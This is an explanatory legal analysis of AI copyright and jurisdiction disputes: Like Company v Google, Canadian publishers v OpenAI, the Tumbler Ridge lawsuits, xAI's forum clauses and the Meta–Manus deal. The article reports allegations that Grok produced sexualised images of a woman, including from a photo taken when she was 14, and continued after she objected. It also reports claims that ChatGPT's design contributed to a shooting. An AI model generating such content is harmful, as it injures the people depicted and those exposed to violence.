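*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs news websites in Hungary, says Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers in 2023 and 2024. A court near Budapest asked the Court of Justice how EU law applies. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, a senior adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026.

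TechnoLlama's *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, a blog post by the law lecturer Andres Guadamuz, recounts that Szpunar asked Google at the March hearing which country's law applied. Google answered that Hungarian law applied because the publisher was claiming protection in Hungary, but that Hungarian law could not govern training outside the country. Google wanted the court to judge each act separately. Under that approach, an answer in Hungary can infringe even if the training abroad was lawful, and the infringement does not make the training unlawful.

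Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He found no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. The publisher also relied on a right of the press that covers only online uses of its publications, and in his view training is not an online use.

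He nevertheless gave an opinion on training in general, though he called parts of that opinion provisional. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) had argued that training is not reproduction in the legal sense. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) disagrees, but concludes that the exception for text and data mining generally permits the copying. The developer must have lawful access to the works, which excludes copies from pirate sites, and must respect the owners' opt-outs.

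Gemini's answers are a separate matter because the chatbot retrieves current web pages and uses them to write a reply. Szpunar would apply the publishers' right to this regardless of where Google trained the model. The right protects an article's wording but not its facts. In his view, Google infringes it if the chatbot gets past a paywall or another effective technical barrier, or if the answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's wording that the reader no longer needs the original. He would hold Google responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it fails to take credible and effective measures against it.

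Szpunar's opinion went against Google on the chatbot's answers, and Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presents it as a defeat for the company. But he accepted that developers may usually train without a licence, which is the point that matters most to them. His opinion does not bind the judges, who had not ruled by early December. Hannes Snellman, a Nordic law firm, expects their decision in 2027.

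### The Canadian publishers get past the first stage

In November 2024 several Canadian news organisations, including the *Toronto Star*, the *Globe and Mail* and the public broadcaster CBC, sued OpenAI in Ontario. They alleged that the company had copied their articles for training, bypassed technical barriers and broken their websites' terms of use. They asked for up to C$20,000 per article under Canada's copyright law. OpenAI replied that it had no office in Ontario and had done the training elsewhere, so an Ontario court should not hear the case.

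A year later the Ontario Superior Court ruled that the case could proceed in Ontario. It found a good arguable case that OpenAI did business in the province by selling its services to customers there. The publishers' terms of use were another link to the province, because they were contracts allegedly made there. The court was also not persuaded that the United States was clearly a better place for the trial.

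The ruling established only jurisdiction to adjudicate. If the publishers cannot connect any copying to Canada, their copyright claim may still fail, much as Getty's did in London. Their contract claim depends less on the location of OpenAI's computers, because a promise not to scrape a website can cover scraping from anywhere. They must still show that OpenAI accepted the terms through a crawler, which reads pages automatically without clicking on anything.

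### Where training needs no licence

A developer that could train anywhere would find large differences between national rules.

| Place | When a company may copy works for training | Can the owner refuse? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | For data analysis and other uses that do not aim at enjoying the work, including commercial ones | Not in general | No unreasonable harm to the owner |
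| Singapore | For computational data analysis, including commercial analysis | No, and a contract cannot remove the exception | Lawful access; no use of the copies for other purposes |
| United States | When a court considers it fair use | Refusal does not settle the question | Purpose, type of work, amount copied, harm to the market |
| European Union | For text and data mining, including commercial mining | Yes, by an opt-out that machines can read | Lawful access |

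Japan's exception dates from a 2018 amendment and is among the broadest in the world. But under government guidance, it does not cover training intended to make a model reproduce the creative expression of particular works. Bypassing technical barriers to copy a database that its owner sells for analysis may also count as unreasonable harm. Singapore's law is more precise about what a company may do, so a developer there has less to dispute in court.

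American law is less predictable. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books when they trained language models on them. But the judge in Anthropic's case held that the company had no right to build a permanent library from pirated books, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. On 29 September 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by training a legal research tool on its material, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). The decision is less relevant to general chatbots because Ross was building a direct competitor to Thomson Reuters' service.

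Losing a copyright case in the United States is also expensive. Courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, if the copyright owner registered the work in time, and class actions can combine the claims of many authors.

In *The Battle for Data*, a study that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) defends the EU's opt-out as a workable compromise, though he thinks an unrestricted exception could produce larger economic gains. He points out that authors keep their rights over what a model produces even where the law allows all training. Those rights are some help to a songwriter whose lyrics a chatbot recites, but not to an illustrator who loses work to a generator that never reproduces a particular picture.

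Opt-outs need a clear format to work. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar accepted a website's robots.txt file as a valid way to opt out. Even a sentence in a site's terms of use might be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Opt-outs suit newspapers better than novelists, because an author whose work appears on other people's websites cannot edit those sites' robots.txt files.

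### Do developers choose a country for its copyright law?

There is little public evidence that developers choose where to train their models based on copyright law. Japan's broad copyright exception took effect in 2019, before the race to build large language models, but the leading American developers have not moved their main training there. They have built their largest training centres mostly in the United States, where copyright law is less certain. OpenAI built in Abilene, Texas, and xAI converted an empty factory in Memphis. Companies choosing such sites usually talk about electricity, land and how quickly they can install chips.

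A favourable copyright law does not help a developer that cannot get enough electricity. The largest data centres cost tens of billions of dollars and operate for years, during which courts can change the law. Stability's choice to train in the United States can also be explained by the availability of chips, since the company needed thousands and Amazon had them for rent there.

Copyright could still influence the choice between otherwise similar sites. In its 2024 consultation on copyright and AI, the British government said that legal uncertainty was undermining investment. But industrial electricity is also unusually expensive in Britain, so copyright may not be the reason that little training happens there.

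Data collection is much easier to move than training because it needs only a few ordinary servers. A developer could copy and clean its data in Singapore and then train in Texas. This would protect it only partly, because sending the data to Texas creates new copies there that are governed by American law. To benefit fully from Singapore's exception, the developer would also have to train in Singapore, where land and electricity are scarce.

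### What recital 106 asks of foreign developers

EU legislators tried to make such moves pointless in the AI Act. Article 53 requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs. Recital 106, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, adds that this duty applies wherever the training takes place. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* describes the stated aim, a "level playing field". Without the recital, a company that trained in France would have to exclude newspapers that had opted out, while a competitor could train on them in Texas and sell its model to the same French customers.

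*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) explains that training is subject to the copyright law of the place where it happens, while the AI Act applies to any model that reaches European users. If EU copyright does not apply to copying in Texas, a company that ignores an opt-out there breaks no EU copyright rule, and a policy of complying with EU copyright would seem to require nothing. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports Quintais's view that the recital causes more confusion than clarity.

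The recital also has less legal weight than an article. As *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out, a recital helps judges interpret the articles, and Article 53 does not mention training abroad. The Court of Justice has long held that a preamble cannot justify departing from a law's provisions.

Supporters of the recital can reasonably answer that the duty is a condition for selling in Europe, not an extension of copyright. Article 53 expressly mentions opt-outs, and a company in Texas can obey a German newspaper's robots.txt file even if no law in Texas requires it. The EU already has rules like this. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that the EU's restrictions on selling animal-tested cosmetics can cover ingredients tested outside the Union, if companies use the results to show that the product is safe in order to sell it in the EU. California's pork law similarly made sales in the state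 depend on how farmers elsewhere kept their pigs. On this reading, the recital is consistent with the article and only makes explicit that foreign training is not exempt.

This reading is the more convincing of the two. Under it, a developer that ignored opt-outs while training a model in Texas would break the AI Act, and the Commission could fine it. But that breach would not itself infringe European copyright, so a publisher could not use the Act to claim damages for the copying. The publisher would have to persuade the AI Office to act, or sue in the United States under American law.

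Developers have partly avoided the dispute through voluntary commitments. Those that signed the copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agreed to follow robots.txt when collecting training data for models they sell in Europe, wherever their crawlers run. xAI and Meta did not sign that chapter, so the legal force of the recital matters more for them. Cornelißen also reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to respect a shared robots.txt signal against training. These promises cannot remove articles from existing models.

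The Court of Justice may not settle soon whether EU law can protect authors against training outside the Union. Szpunar discusses the issue in his opinion, but he also advises the Court to reject the questions about training. If the judges follow that advice, they need not decide the issue.

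## The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits and the choice of court

Publishers who sue over AI training may have to do so in the country where the developer trained its model. The people suing OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, however, could choose between Canada, where the shooting happened, and San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Victims, witnesses and the provincial government have all sued in San Francisco. The victims' lawyers think Californian law could bring their clients far more money. OpenAI wants the victims' cases heard in British Columbia, and the court does not appear to have ruled on that request by early December 2026.

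### What the claimants allege

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and finally herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she then opened a second one. According to The Associated Press (2026), the company has said that it considered alerting the police when it banned the account but did not.

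Most of what the claimants allege goes beyond what OpenAI has admitted. They allege that its safety team identified the shooter as a credible threat eight months before the attack and recommended calling the RCMP, Canada's national police, but that the company's leaders overruled the team. According to Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026), they suggest the leaders did so because a report to the police would have exposed the volume of conversations about violence on ChatGPT. Edelson PC (2026), an American law firm acting for the families, says they also allege in their complaints that OpenAI again did nothing when the shooter continued the same conversations on her second account.

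The April suits also blame the product's design, calling the attack an "entirely foreseeable result of deliberate design choices", according to CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*. No court has tested these allegations.

| Filed in 2026 | Claimants | Court | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Maya Gebala, a badly injured 12-year-old, with her mother and sister | Supreme Court of British Columbia | Withdrawn; the family sued again in California |
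| 29 April | Seven suits for victims and their families | Federal court in San Francisco | Pending; OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
| 2 September | Thirty suits by people at the school, including students, teachers and a principal | Federal court in San Francisco | Pending; OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
| 21 September | Government of British Columbia | Federal court in San Francisco | Pending |

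The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). His government claims damages for negligence and plans to spend any award on the community, including a new school. Because it seeks compensation rather than a fine, the American rule against enforcing foreign penalties should not apply.

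All the claimants must show that OpenAI is legally responsible for a crime that someone else committed. Colin Doyle, a law professor at LMU in Los Angeles, told CBC News that the American legal system generally "disfavors" holding a company responsible for other people's independent actions. California has made an exception for psychotherapists since 1976, when its Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff* that they must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Extending that duty to a chatbot company would be a big step, especially if the user had not named a particular victim.

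OpenAI also argues that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). That defence fits the claims about ChatGPT's answers much better than the claim that managers should have called the police.

### Why a Canadian would sue in California

John Rice, the Vancouver lawyer who represents the victims, says the main reason for suing in California is money (Mach 2026, *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*). In 1978 the Supreme Court of Canada capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000, or roughly C$475,000 after inflation. California has no such cap outside medical malpractice. When a child dies, British Columbia's law compensates the parents mainly for lost financial support, so Rice says they can recover almost nothing. In California, parents can also claim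 for the loss of the child's love and companionship.

Punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the harm it caused, differ even more between the two countries. Mach puts the largest Canadian award at C$1.5 million, although a Quebec judge awarded far more in a tobacco class action in 2015. Some American juries have awarded billions, but judges often reduce such awards.

Claimants in an American federal court generally have a constitutional right to a jury when they seek damages. British Columbia also has civil juries, but a judge can refuse one if the issues are too complex. Lawyers in both places may work for a share of the winnings. The loser in British Columbia usually has to pay part of the winner's legal costs, while each side in the United States normally pays its own lawyers, so a family that sues in San Francisco risks less money if it loses.

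American procedure also gives claimants more access to a company's records and staff. Each side in a federal case can normally question up to ten witnesses under oath before trial. In British Columbia, a claimant can usually question only one representative of a corporate opponent, for up to seven hours, unless the judge allows more. The difference matters when the main dispute is about what several employees told their managers.

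The choice of court may determine whether a jury can consider an apology. Last spring OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police. A British Columbia statute prevents claimants from using an apology as evidence of fault. The federal rules of evidence have no such ban, so a jury in San Francisco could probably read the letter.

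By suing in California, the claimants have already gained a court order to release most of the shooter's ChatGPT logs. OpenAI had refused the province's request for the logs, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley issued the order on 3 December, although OpenAI wanted the logs kept under seal. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had relied partly on British Columbia's privacy law. The judge called this a "vague reference" and noted that the province itself opposed the secrecy. She withheld conversations about weapons and explosives and set the release of the rest for 8 December.

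### OpenAI asks for British Columbia

OpenAI's request relies on forum non conveniens, a court's power to decline a case that another court is better placed to hear. The company argues that British Columbia's judges and jurors should assess the shooting because it involves the province's police, mental-health care, gun laws and schools. It says the province's interest "far outweighs" California's general interest in regulating companies based there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI also says that much of the evidence about what caused the attack is in British Columbia, where a California court has no power to summon witnesses (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*).

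An American judge first asks whether the other country has an adequate court. British Columbia's courts easily qualify. The harm occurred there, and Blakes' *Connections Matter* (2026) explains that the province's Court of Appeal recently confirmed that provincial privacy law can apply to foreign companies operating online. OpenAI could hardly deny the jurisdiction of a court it has asked for, and judges usually require the defendant to accept the foreign court's jurisdiction as a condition of dismissal.

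The judge then weighs practical matters, such as the location of witnesses, against public ones, such as local interest in the dispute. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), relatives of people killed in a plane crash in Scotland sued the American manufacturers in the United States because American law was more generous. The US Supreme Court ruled that the case could be dismissed in favour of the Scottish courts. It held that less favourable foreign law should not normally carry substantial weight, and that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less respect than an American's. The federal appeals court that covers California went further in 2001. It upheld the dismissal of a suit over a New Zealand plane crash even though New Zealand law barred the victims from suing for compensation and instead offered them payments from a public scheme.

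These precedents make OpenAI's request a serious threat to the claimants. But the plane makers had designed and built a product long before a distant accident, while the Tumbler Ridge claims center on a decision made at OpenAI's headquarters. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, gave that as the reason for suing in California. The same appeals court has also sided with some foreign claimants who sued a company where it was based. In 2011 it revived a pollution suit by Peruvian villagers against Occidental Petroleum, then based in Los Angeles, partly because an American environmental group had joined the suit.

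Courts in each country can help gather evidence for cases in the other, so the location of the evidence may matter less than OpenAI suggests. A Californian judge can ask Canadian courts to question a police officer or school official, though this is slow. Someone suing in British Columbia can ask an American court to order OpenAI's employees to give evidence. The important witnesses are in San Francisco if the parties mostly dispute what OpenAI knew, and in British Columbia if they mostly dispute whether a call would have led the police to prevent the attack.

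OpenAI took the opposite position when Canadian news publishers sued it over copyright. The Canadian law firm RBS notes that OpenAI told the Ontario courts the United States was the more appropriate place for the case. OpenAI lost its appeal in Ontario in November, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). The two positions are legally consistent because the copying allegedly took place outside Canada and the shooting inside it. Even so, OpenAI appears to be forum shopping, as the claimants are.

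A dismissal often ends a case in practice. David Robertson, an American law professor, surveyed dismissed cases in 1987 and found that fewer than 4% reached trial abroad. The Tumbler Ridge claimants would probably do better, since they already have lawyers in Vancouver and a government on their side, but they would still lose much of their bargaining power.

### Which law would a Californian judge apply?

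If the cases stay in San Francisco, California's rules on damages will not necessarily apply. A federal judge must use California's method for choosing the governing law, which takes each issue separately. The judge first asks whether the two jurisdictions' laws differ on the issue, then whether each jurisdiction has a real interest in applying its own law to these facts. If both do, the judge applies the law of the jurisdiction whose interests would suffer more if its law were not applied.

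British Columbia and California clearly differ on damages for pain and suffering, so the judge must ask whom the Canadian cap on those damages protects. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), a Mexican man died in a car accident in California, and his family sued Californian defendants. Mexico limited damages for wrongful death, but California's Supreme Court applied Californian law. It found that such limits protect defendants from excessive liability, and that Mexico had no interest in protecting Californian defendants from Mexican claimants.

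The Tumbler Ridge claimants can make the same argument. Canada's highest court adopted its cap partly out of concern for the social cost of large awards, but OpenAI, which would pay any award against it, is an American company. However, the accident in *Hurtado* happened in California. California's Supreme Court reached a different result in *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), where a man breathed asbestos at an Oklahoma refinery and fell ill after moving to California. The court applied an Oklahoma time limit, protecting the New York company that made the refinery's boiler, because a state may limit liability for business within its borders even when the company is from elsewhere. OpenAI can argue that it served a user in British Columbia, so British Columbia's law should determine its liability.

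The claimants' strongest argument for applying Californian law concerns punitive damages. These exist mainly to deter misconduct, and the alleged misconduct took place in San Francisco. California has an interest in how managers there respond to a warning of violence. British Columbia would lose little if a Californian company paid more than Canadian law requires, and the province's government has chosen to sue in California. The judge could therefore apply Californian law to punitive damages and Canadian law to compensation for pain and suffering.

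An EU court would reach an answer more directly. Under the Rome II Regulation, the law of the country where the damage occurs usually governs an injury claim, including the amount of damages, wherever the defendant acted. Judges can depart from this rule if both sides live in the same country or the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country. On the facts of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia law would apply under the usual rule. The rule makes results easier to predict, but it also makes a developer's liability for the same decision depend on where the victim was injured.

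Moving the cases to British Columbia would almost certainly subject them to the Canadian cap. Canadian courts apply the law of the place where a wrong occurred. An Ontario appeals court also held in 2002 that the cap is a procedural rule, which applies in a Canadian court even if the accident happened in New York.

### One injury, two awards

Suppose a 12-year-old survives a similar attack with permanent brain damage, and a jury finds the chatbot's developer 25% responsible and the attacker 75%. She needs C$10 million for care and lost earnings, and the jury values her pain and suffering at C$12 million. The attacker is dead and left no money. These figures are invented, except for the Canadian cap and Mach's figure for the largest Canadian punitive award.

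| What the developer pays | British Columbia's law | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Care and lost earnings | C$10 million | C$10 million |
| Pain and suffering | C$0.475 million | C$3 million |
| Total without punitive damages | C$10.475 million | C$13 million |
| Punitive damages, if the jury awards them | C$1.5 million | C$13 million |
| Total with punitive damages | C$11.975 million | C$26 million |

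The Californian figure for pain and suffering is C$3 million, a quarter of C$12 million, because a 1986 ballot measure makes each defendant pay only its own share of such damages. A state appeals court applied this rule in 1991 to a bar that had failed to prevent an attack on a customer. For care and lost earnings, California lets the victim collect the full amount from either wrongdoer. British Columbia lets an innocent victim collect the full amount for all her losses from either wrongdoer, so the developer pays the whole capped sum for pain and suffering there.

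Comparing the cap with an uncapped Californian verdict therefore exaggerates the difference for a defendant that shares the blame. In this example, the Californian award is about a quarter larger without punitive damages. Punitive damages widen the gap greatly, but California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The example sets them equal to the other damages, a ratio that the US Supreme Court has suggested may be close to the constitutional limit when those other damages are large.

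The difference is starker if the child dies immediately. If the jury values the parents' loss of companionship at C$12 million, the developer would owe C$3 million of it under California law and nothing under British Columbia law.

### Clauses that choose the court

Developers try to settle the choice of court in advance through their terms of service. xAI's terms require disputes to be heard in Texas courts, and the company relied on them when Ashley St. Clair sued it in New York on 15 January 2026. St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, alleged that Grok had made sexualised images of her from ordinary photographs, including one taken when she was 14, and had continued after she objected. She claimed that Grok was an unsafe product and a public nuisance.

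xAI moved the case from state to federal court and sued St. Clair in Texas the same day for breaking her agreement. Its argument was that she had accepted the terms as a user and so had to sue there. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, said St. Clair would defend her choice of New York. The filings left judges in two states to deal with the same dispute. St. Clair's difficulty is that she did have an account. In her favour, she complains about pictures that other people requested, and they could have requested them if she had never used Grok.

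xAI has lost a similar argument against another user. In a proposed class action over privacy, a federal judge in California refused to send the case to Texas, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. Grok's sign-up and chat screens had not given reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms that contained the clause. A company can fix this by redesigning the screen and making new users tick a box, so the ruling will help fewer people as sign-up pages improve.

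American courts usually enforce a choice-of-court clause once a consumer has clearly accepted it. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a couple from Washington State had to sue in Florida because of a clause on the back of their cruise ticket, although they had no chance to negotiate it. Judges make exceptions for fraud, serious unfairness and, in some states, clauses that would remove important consumer rights.

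Other legal orders protect consumers more. In *Douez v. Facebook* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada let a woman sue Facebook in British Columbia even though its terms required suits to be brought in California, partly because Facebook had far more bargaining power and privacy rights are important. EU law lets consumers sue a business in their home country if it directs its activities there. A clause agreed before a dispute arises can give consumers additional courts, but it cannot remove that right.

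A court-selection clause generally does not bind people who never accepted it, though there are exceptions, for instance for someone who bases a claim on the contract or is closely involved in it. A woman with no X or xAI account who finds that a stranger has used Grok to undress her photograph fits neither exception. The Tumbler Ridge victims are in a similar position, because their claims do not depend on any agreement of their own with OpenAI. Even if such a clause did bind them, it would not help OpenAI move the lawsuits out of California, since its standard terms have named the courts of San Francisco.

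### Taking a judgment abroad

If Judge Corley sends the cases to British Columbia, claimants who win there may have to return to California to collect. Under a California statute, the state's courts recognise a final foreign money judgment unless, for example, the foreign court lacked jurisdiction, the defendant received no proper notice, or the judgment conflicts with basic public policy. An award of compensation from British Columbia would very probably be recognised. OpenAI might still argue in California that an award based on ChatGPT's words violates the First Amendment, a defence it could not use directly in Canada.

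The judge could ask OpenAI to promise to pay any final Canadian judgment. A New York judge imposed such a condition on Union Carbide in 1986 when he sent claims over the Bhopal gas disaster to India. An appeals court struck down the condition the next year because New York law already let the victims enforce an Indian judgment.

Foreign courts may resist enforcing American judgments, mainly because of punitive damages. In 1992 Germany's highest civil court enforced the compensation in a Californian judgment but refused to enforce US$400,000 in punitive damages. If the Tumbler Ridge claimants win in San Francisco, they will not need to enforce the judgment abroad, because OpenAI has ample assets in the United States.

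The 2019 Hague Convention would not help much with a Canadian judgment. When it took effect for Britain in July 2025, the United States had signed but not ratified it, and Canada had not joined. Even between members, the convention's ground for enforcing physical injury judgments applies only if the act or omission that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. OpenAI could argue that its omission took place in California. The claimants would then need another basis, such as OpenAI's agreement to be sued in British Columbia. The convention also lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages.

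The convention would help people whose photographs Grok altered even less, because it excludes privacy and defamation. If a woman in Berlin won damages from xAI in a German court for violating her privacy, she would have to rely on American state law to collect them, even if the United States ratified the convention.

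## Manus and the limits of moving a company

While OpenAI is trying to move a set of lawsuits to another country, Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in mid-2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. In April 2026 China ordered the two companies to undo the deal, although Meta was American and Manus was by then Singaporean, and they complied. The move gave Manus access to American investors and buyers, but China kept its power over the people and companies behind the product.

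### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus's agent carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces it to Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022. That company's engineers reportedly built the early version. The founders set up a Singaporean company around 2023 and released the product in March 2025.

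That spring Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in Manus. The US Treasury then examined whether the investment broke American limits on funding sensitive technology, according to BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control*. In July Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. Newswav's *China orders Meta to unwind US$2b buy of AI startup Manus*, a Reuters report, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Manus did not ask Chinese regulators for approval. It also says that Manus closed its Chinese offices, while BISI says that Manus cut its Chinese team from 120 people to 40.

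| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Manus announces that it is joining Meta |
| 8 January 2026 | China's commerce ministry says it will assess the deal |
| March | Chinese officials summon co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, who then reportedly cannot leave China |
| 27 April | China's planning agency prohibits the acquisition and orders the parties to withdraw |
| By 12 June | Meta has cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus |
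| 1 September | Manus is independent again, under its founders |
| 8 October | Manus's parent company announces more than $500 million in new funding |

The April decision was one line long and did not name Meta (OPB, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). By then Meta had started building Manus's technology into its own chatbots, and Manus's staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices. Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026) describes the separation that followed. Manus also had to delete some user data. Nobody outside the two companies can check whether Meta's engineers kept what they had learned.

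Manus was in good financial health afterward. Earlier shareholders, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, reportedly bought it back from Meta for $2 billion (Caixin, 2026, *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵*). The October funding reportedly valued it at $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*).

### The links China kept

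| Link to China | What it let the government do | Did the government use it? |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' presence in China | Stop them from leaving | Reportedly, from March |
| Beijing Butterfly Effect, of which Xiao held 28% in early 2025 | Give orders to a Chinese company and treat the sale as investment in China | Probably, but the decision does not explain its legal basis |
| Technology that engineers developed in China | Require an export licence | The ministry assessed this but announced no finding |
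| Data and money that may have left China | Apply rules on data transfers and outbound investment | The ministry assessed this but announced no finding |
| Chinese shareholders such as Tencent | Press them to help reverse the sale | They bought the company back; no official pressure is public |
| A foreign buyer taking control | Review the deal for national security | Yes |

China has publicly confirmed using only one of these powers against the deal, the security review. Chinese law defines foreign investment as investment in China that a foreigner makes "directly or indirectly". Under rules in force since 2021, a foreign buyer must notify the government before taking control of a Chinese business in certain sectors, including key technologies and important internet services. A buyer with less than half the shares can still have control if it can influence decisions. *The Meta-Manus deal*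 (Zhou, 2026) describes a review of up to three stages, lasting 15, 30 and 60 working days. Officials can then approve the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the parties have already completed a prohibited deal, they must restore the situation that existed before it, and they cannot appeal.

It is harder to explain how the sale of a Singaporean company counted as investment in China. The decision prohibited the acquisition of the "Manus project" and did not mention shares in any company. The Chambers analysis infers that officials saw the research in Beijing, the team's move and the sale to Meta as stages of one project, which remained Chinese after its owners registered a company elsewhere. This reading is plausible, but the analysis acknowledges that it is a reconstruction. Under this reading, founders also cannot tell how many ties they must cut, or for how long, before China stops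 treating a company as Chinese.

The technology export rules may have been weaker than many accounts suggest, although Zhou thinks they raised serious concerns. According to the Chambers analysis, the entry in China's export catalogue that commentators usually cite covers speech technology and AI interfaces only if they are specifically designed for Chinese or minority languages. Manus sold mainly to customers abroad, so the entry may not cover its agent.

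Accounts also differ on whether the founders were free to leave China. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that China had barred them from leaving, whereas the *Wall Street Journal* described guidance, not a formal ban. The difference may have mattered little to a chief executive whose company was in Singapore. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* cites an August *Financial Times* report that China planned to lift the restriction and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. Regulators had told Manus that they would not interfere with its business once it had separated from Meta.

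The day after the order, the consultancy Trivium China (2026) observed that it was unclear what China could do if Meta ignored it. Meta prepared to comply anyway. Its social networks are blocked in China, but Chinese companies that advertise to customers abroad paid it about $18 billion in 2024, or 11% of its revenue. An AI company is also worth less to a buyer if its chief executive and chief scientist cannot leave another country. Meta has not explained which of these mattered more. Either way, China did not have to enforce its order in Singapore.

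### What Singapore and the United States could do

Singapore had the most obvious formal link to Manus, which was incorporated and based there, but it made little use of that link. Companies in Singapore can choose whether to notify the competition authority of a merger. Gan (2026), replying as trade minister in *Written reply to PQ on review on local AI start-up Manus' acquisition*, told parliament that nobody had notified the authority of the Manus acquisition and that the authority saw no reason to review it.

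After China's decision, Singapore did not try to save the deal. A minister, Chee Hong Tat, said in July that China had broken no Singaporean law and that a technology company's home government decides whether it may leave (China Economic Review, *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). The next month, Gan said in a *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach* (2026) that a government enforcing its laws in Singapore without consent would breach the country's sovereignty. Singapore treats American law the same way. Asked about smuggled AI technology, its home affairs minister replied that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls (Shanmugam, *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*). A company that moves to Singapore therefore gets a stable place to do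 business but should not expect help against the government it left.

The United States had more power over American investment in Manus than over Manus itself. Its main investment review, by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), covers foreign investment in American businesses, but here the buyer was American. A separate rule has restricted some American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025. According to the Reuters report, reincorporating in Singapore allowed Manus's parent company to get around such restrictions, as well as China's limits on moving technology and capital abroad.

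Washington might have been able to stop Meta from buying Manus, but it could not make China accept the sale. Any one of several governments can often block an international deal, so no single government can guarantee that it goes through. The US Justice Department was willing to allow a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, with limited changes, but the European Commission prohibited it in 2001.

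The United States has also disregarded where a company is registered. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but Congress treated it as Chinese and passed a law in 2024 to force the sale of TikTok's American business. ByteDance's stake in that business fell below 20% in early 2026. The Chambers analysis finds that the two governments had similar concerns but used very different procedures. Congress published its reasons and the US Supreme Court reviewed the law, whereas the decision on Manus was one line long and there was no appeal.

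### Chinese rules against foreign orders

China asserted authority beyond its borders in the Manus case while strengthening its defences against other governments that do the same. In January 2021 its commerce ministry adopted rules against foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from trading normally with third countries, as Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued two decrees. Decree 834 allows countermeasures against foreigners who disrupt or discriminate against China's supply chains, and Decree 835 deals with "improper" foreign jurisdiction in general.

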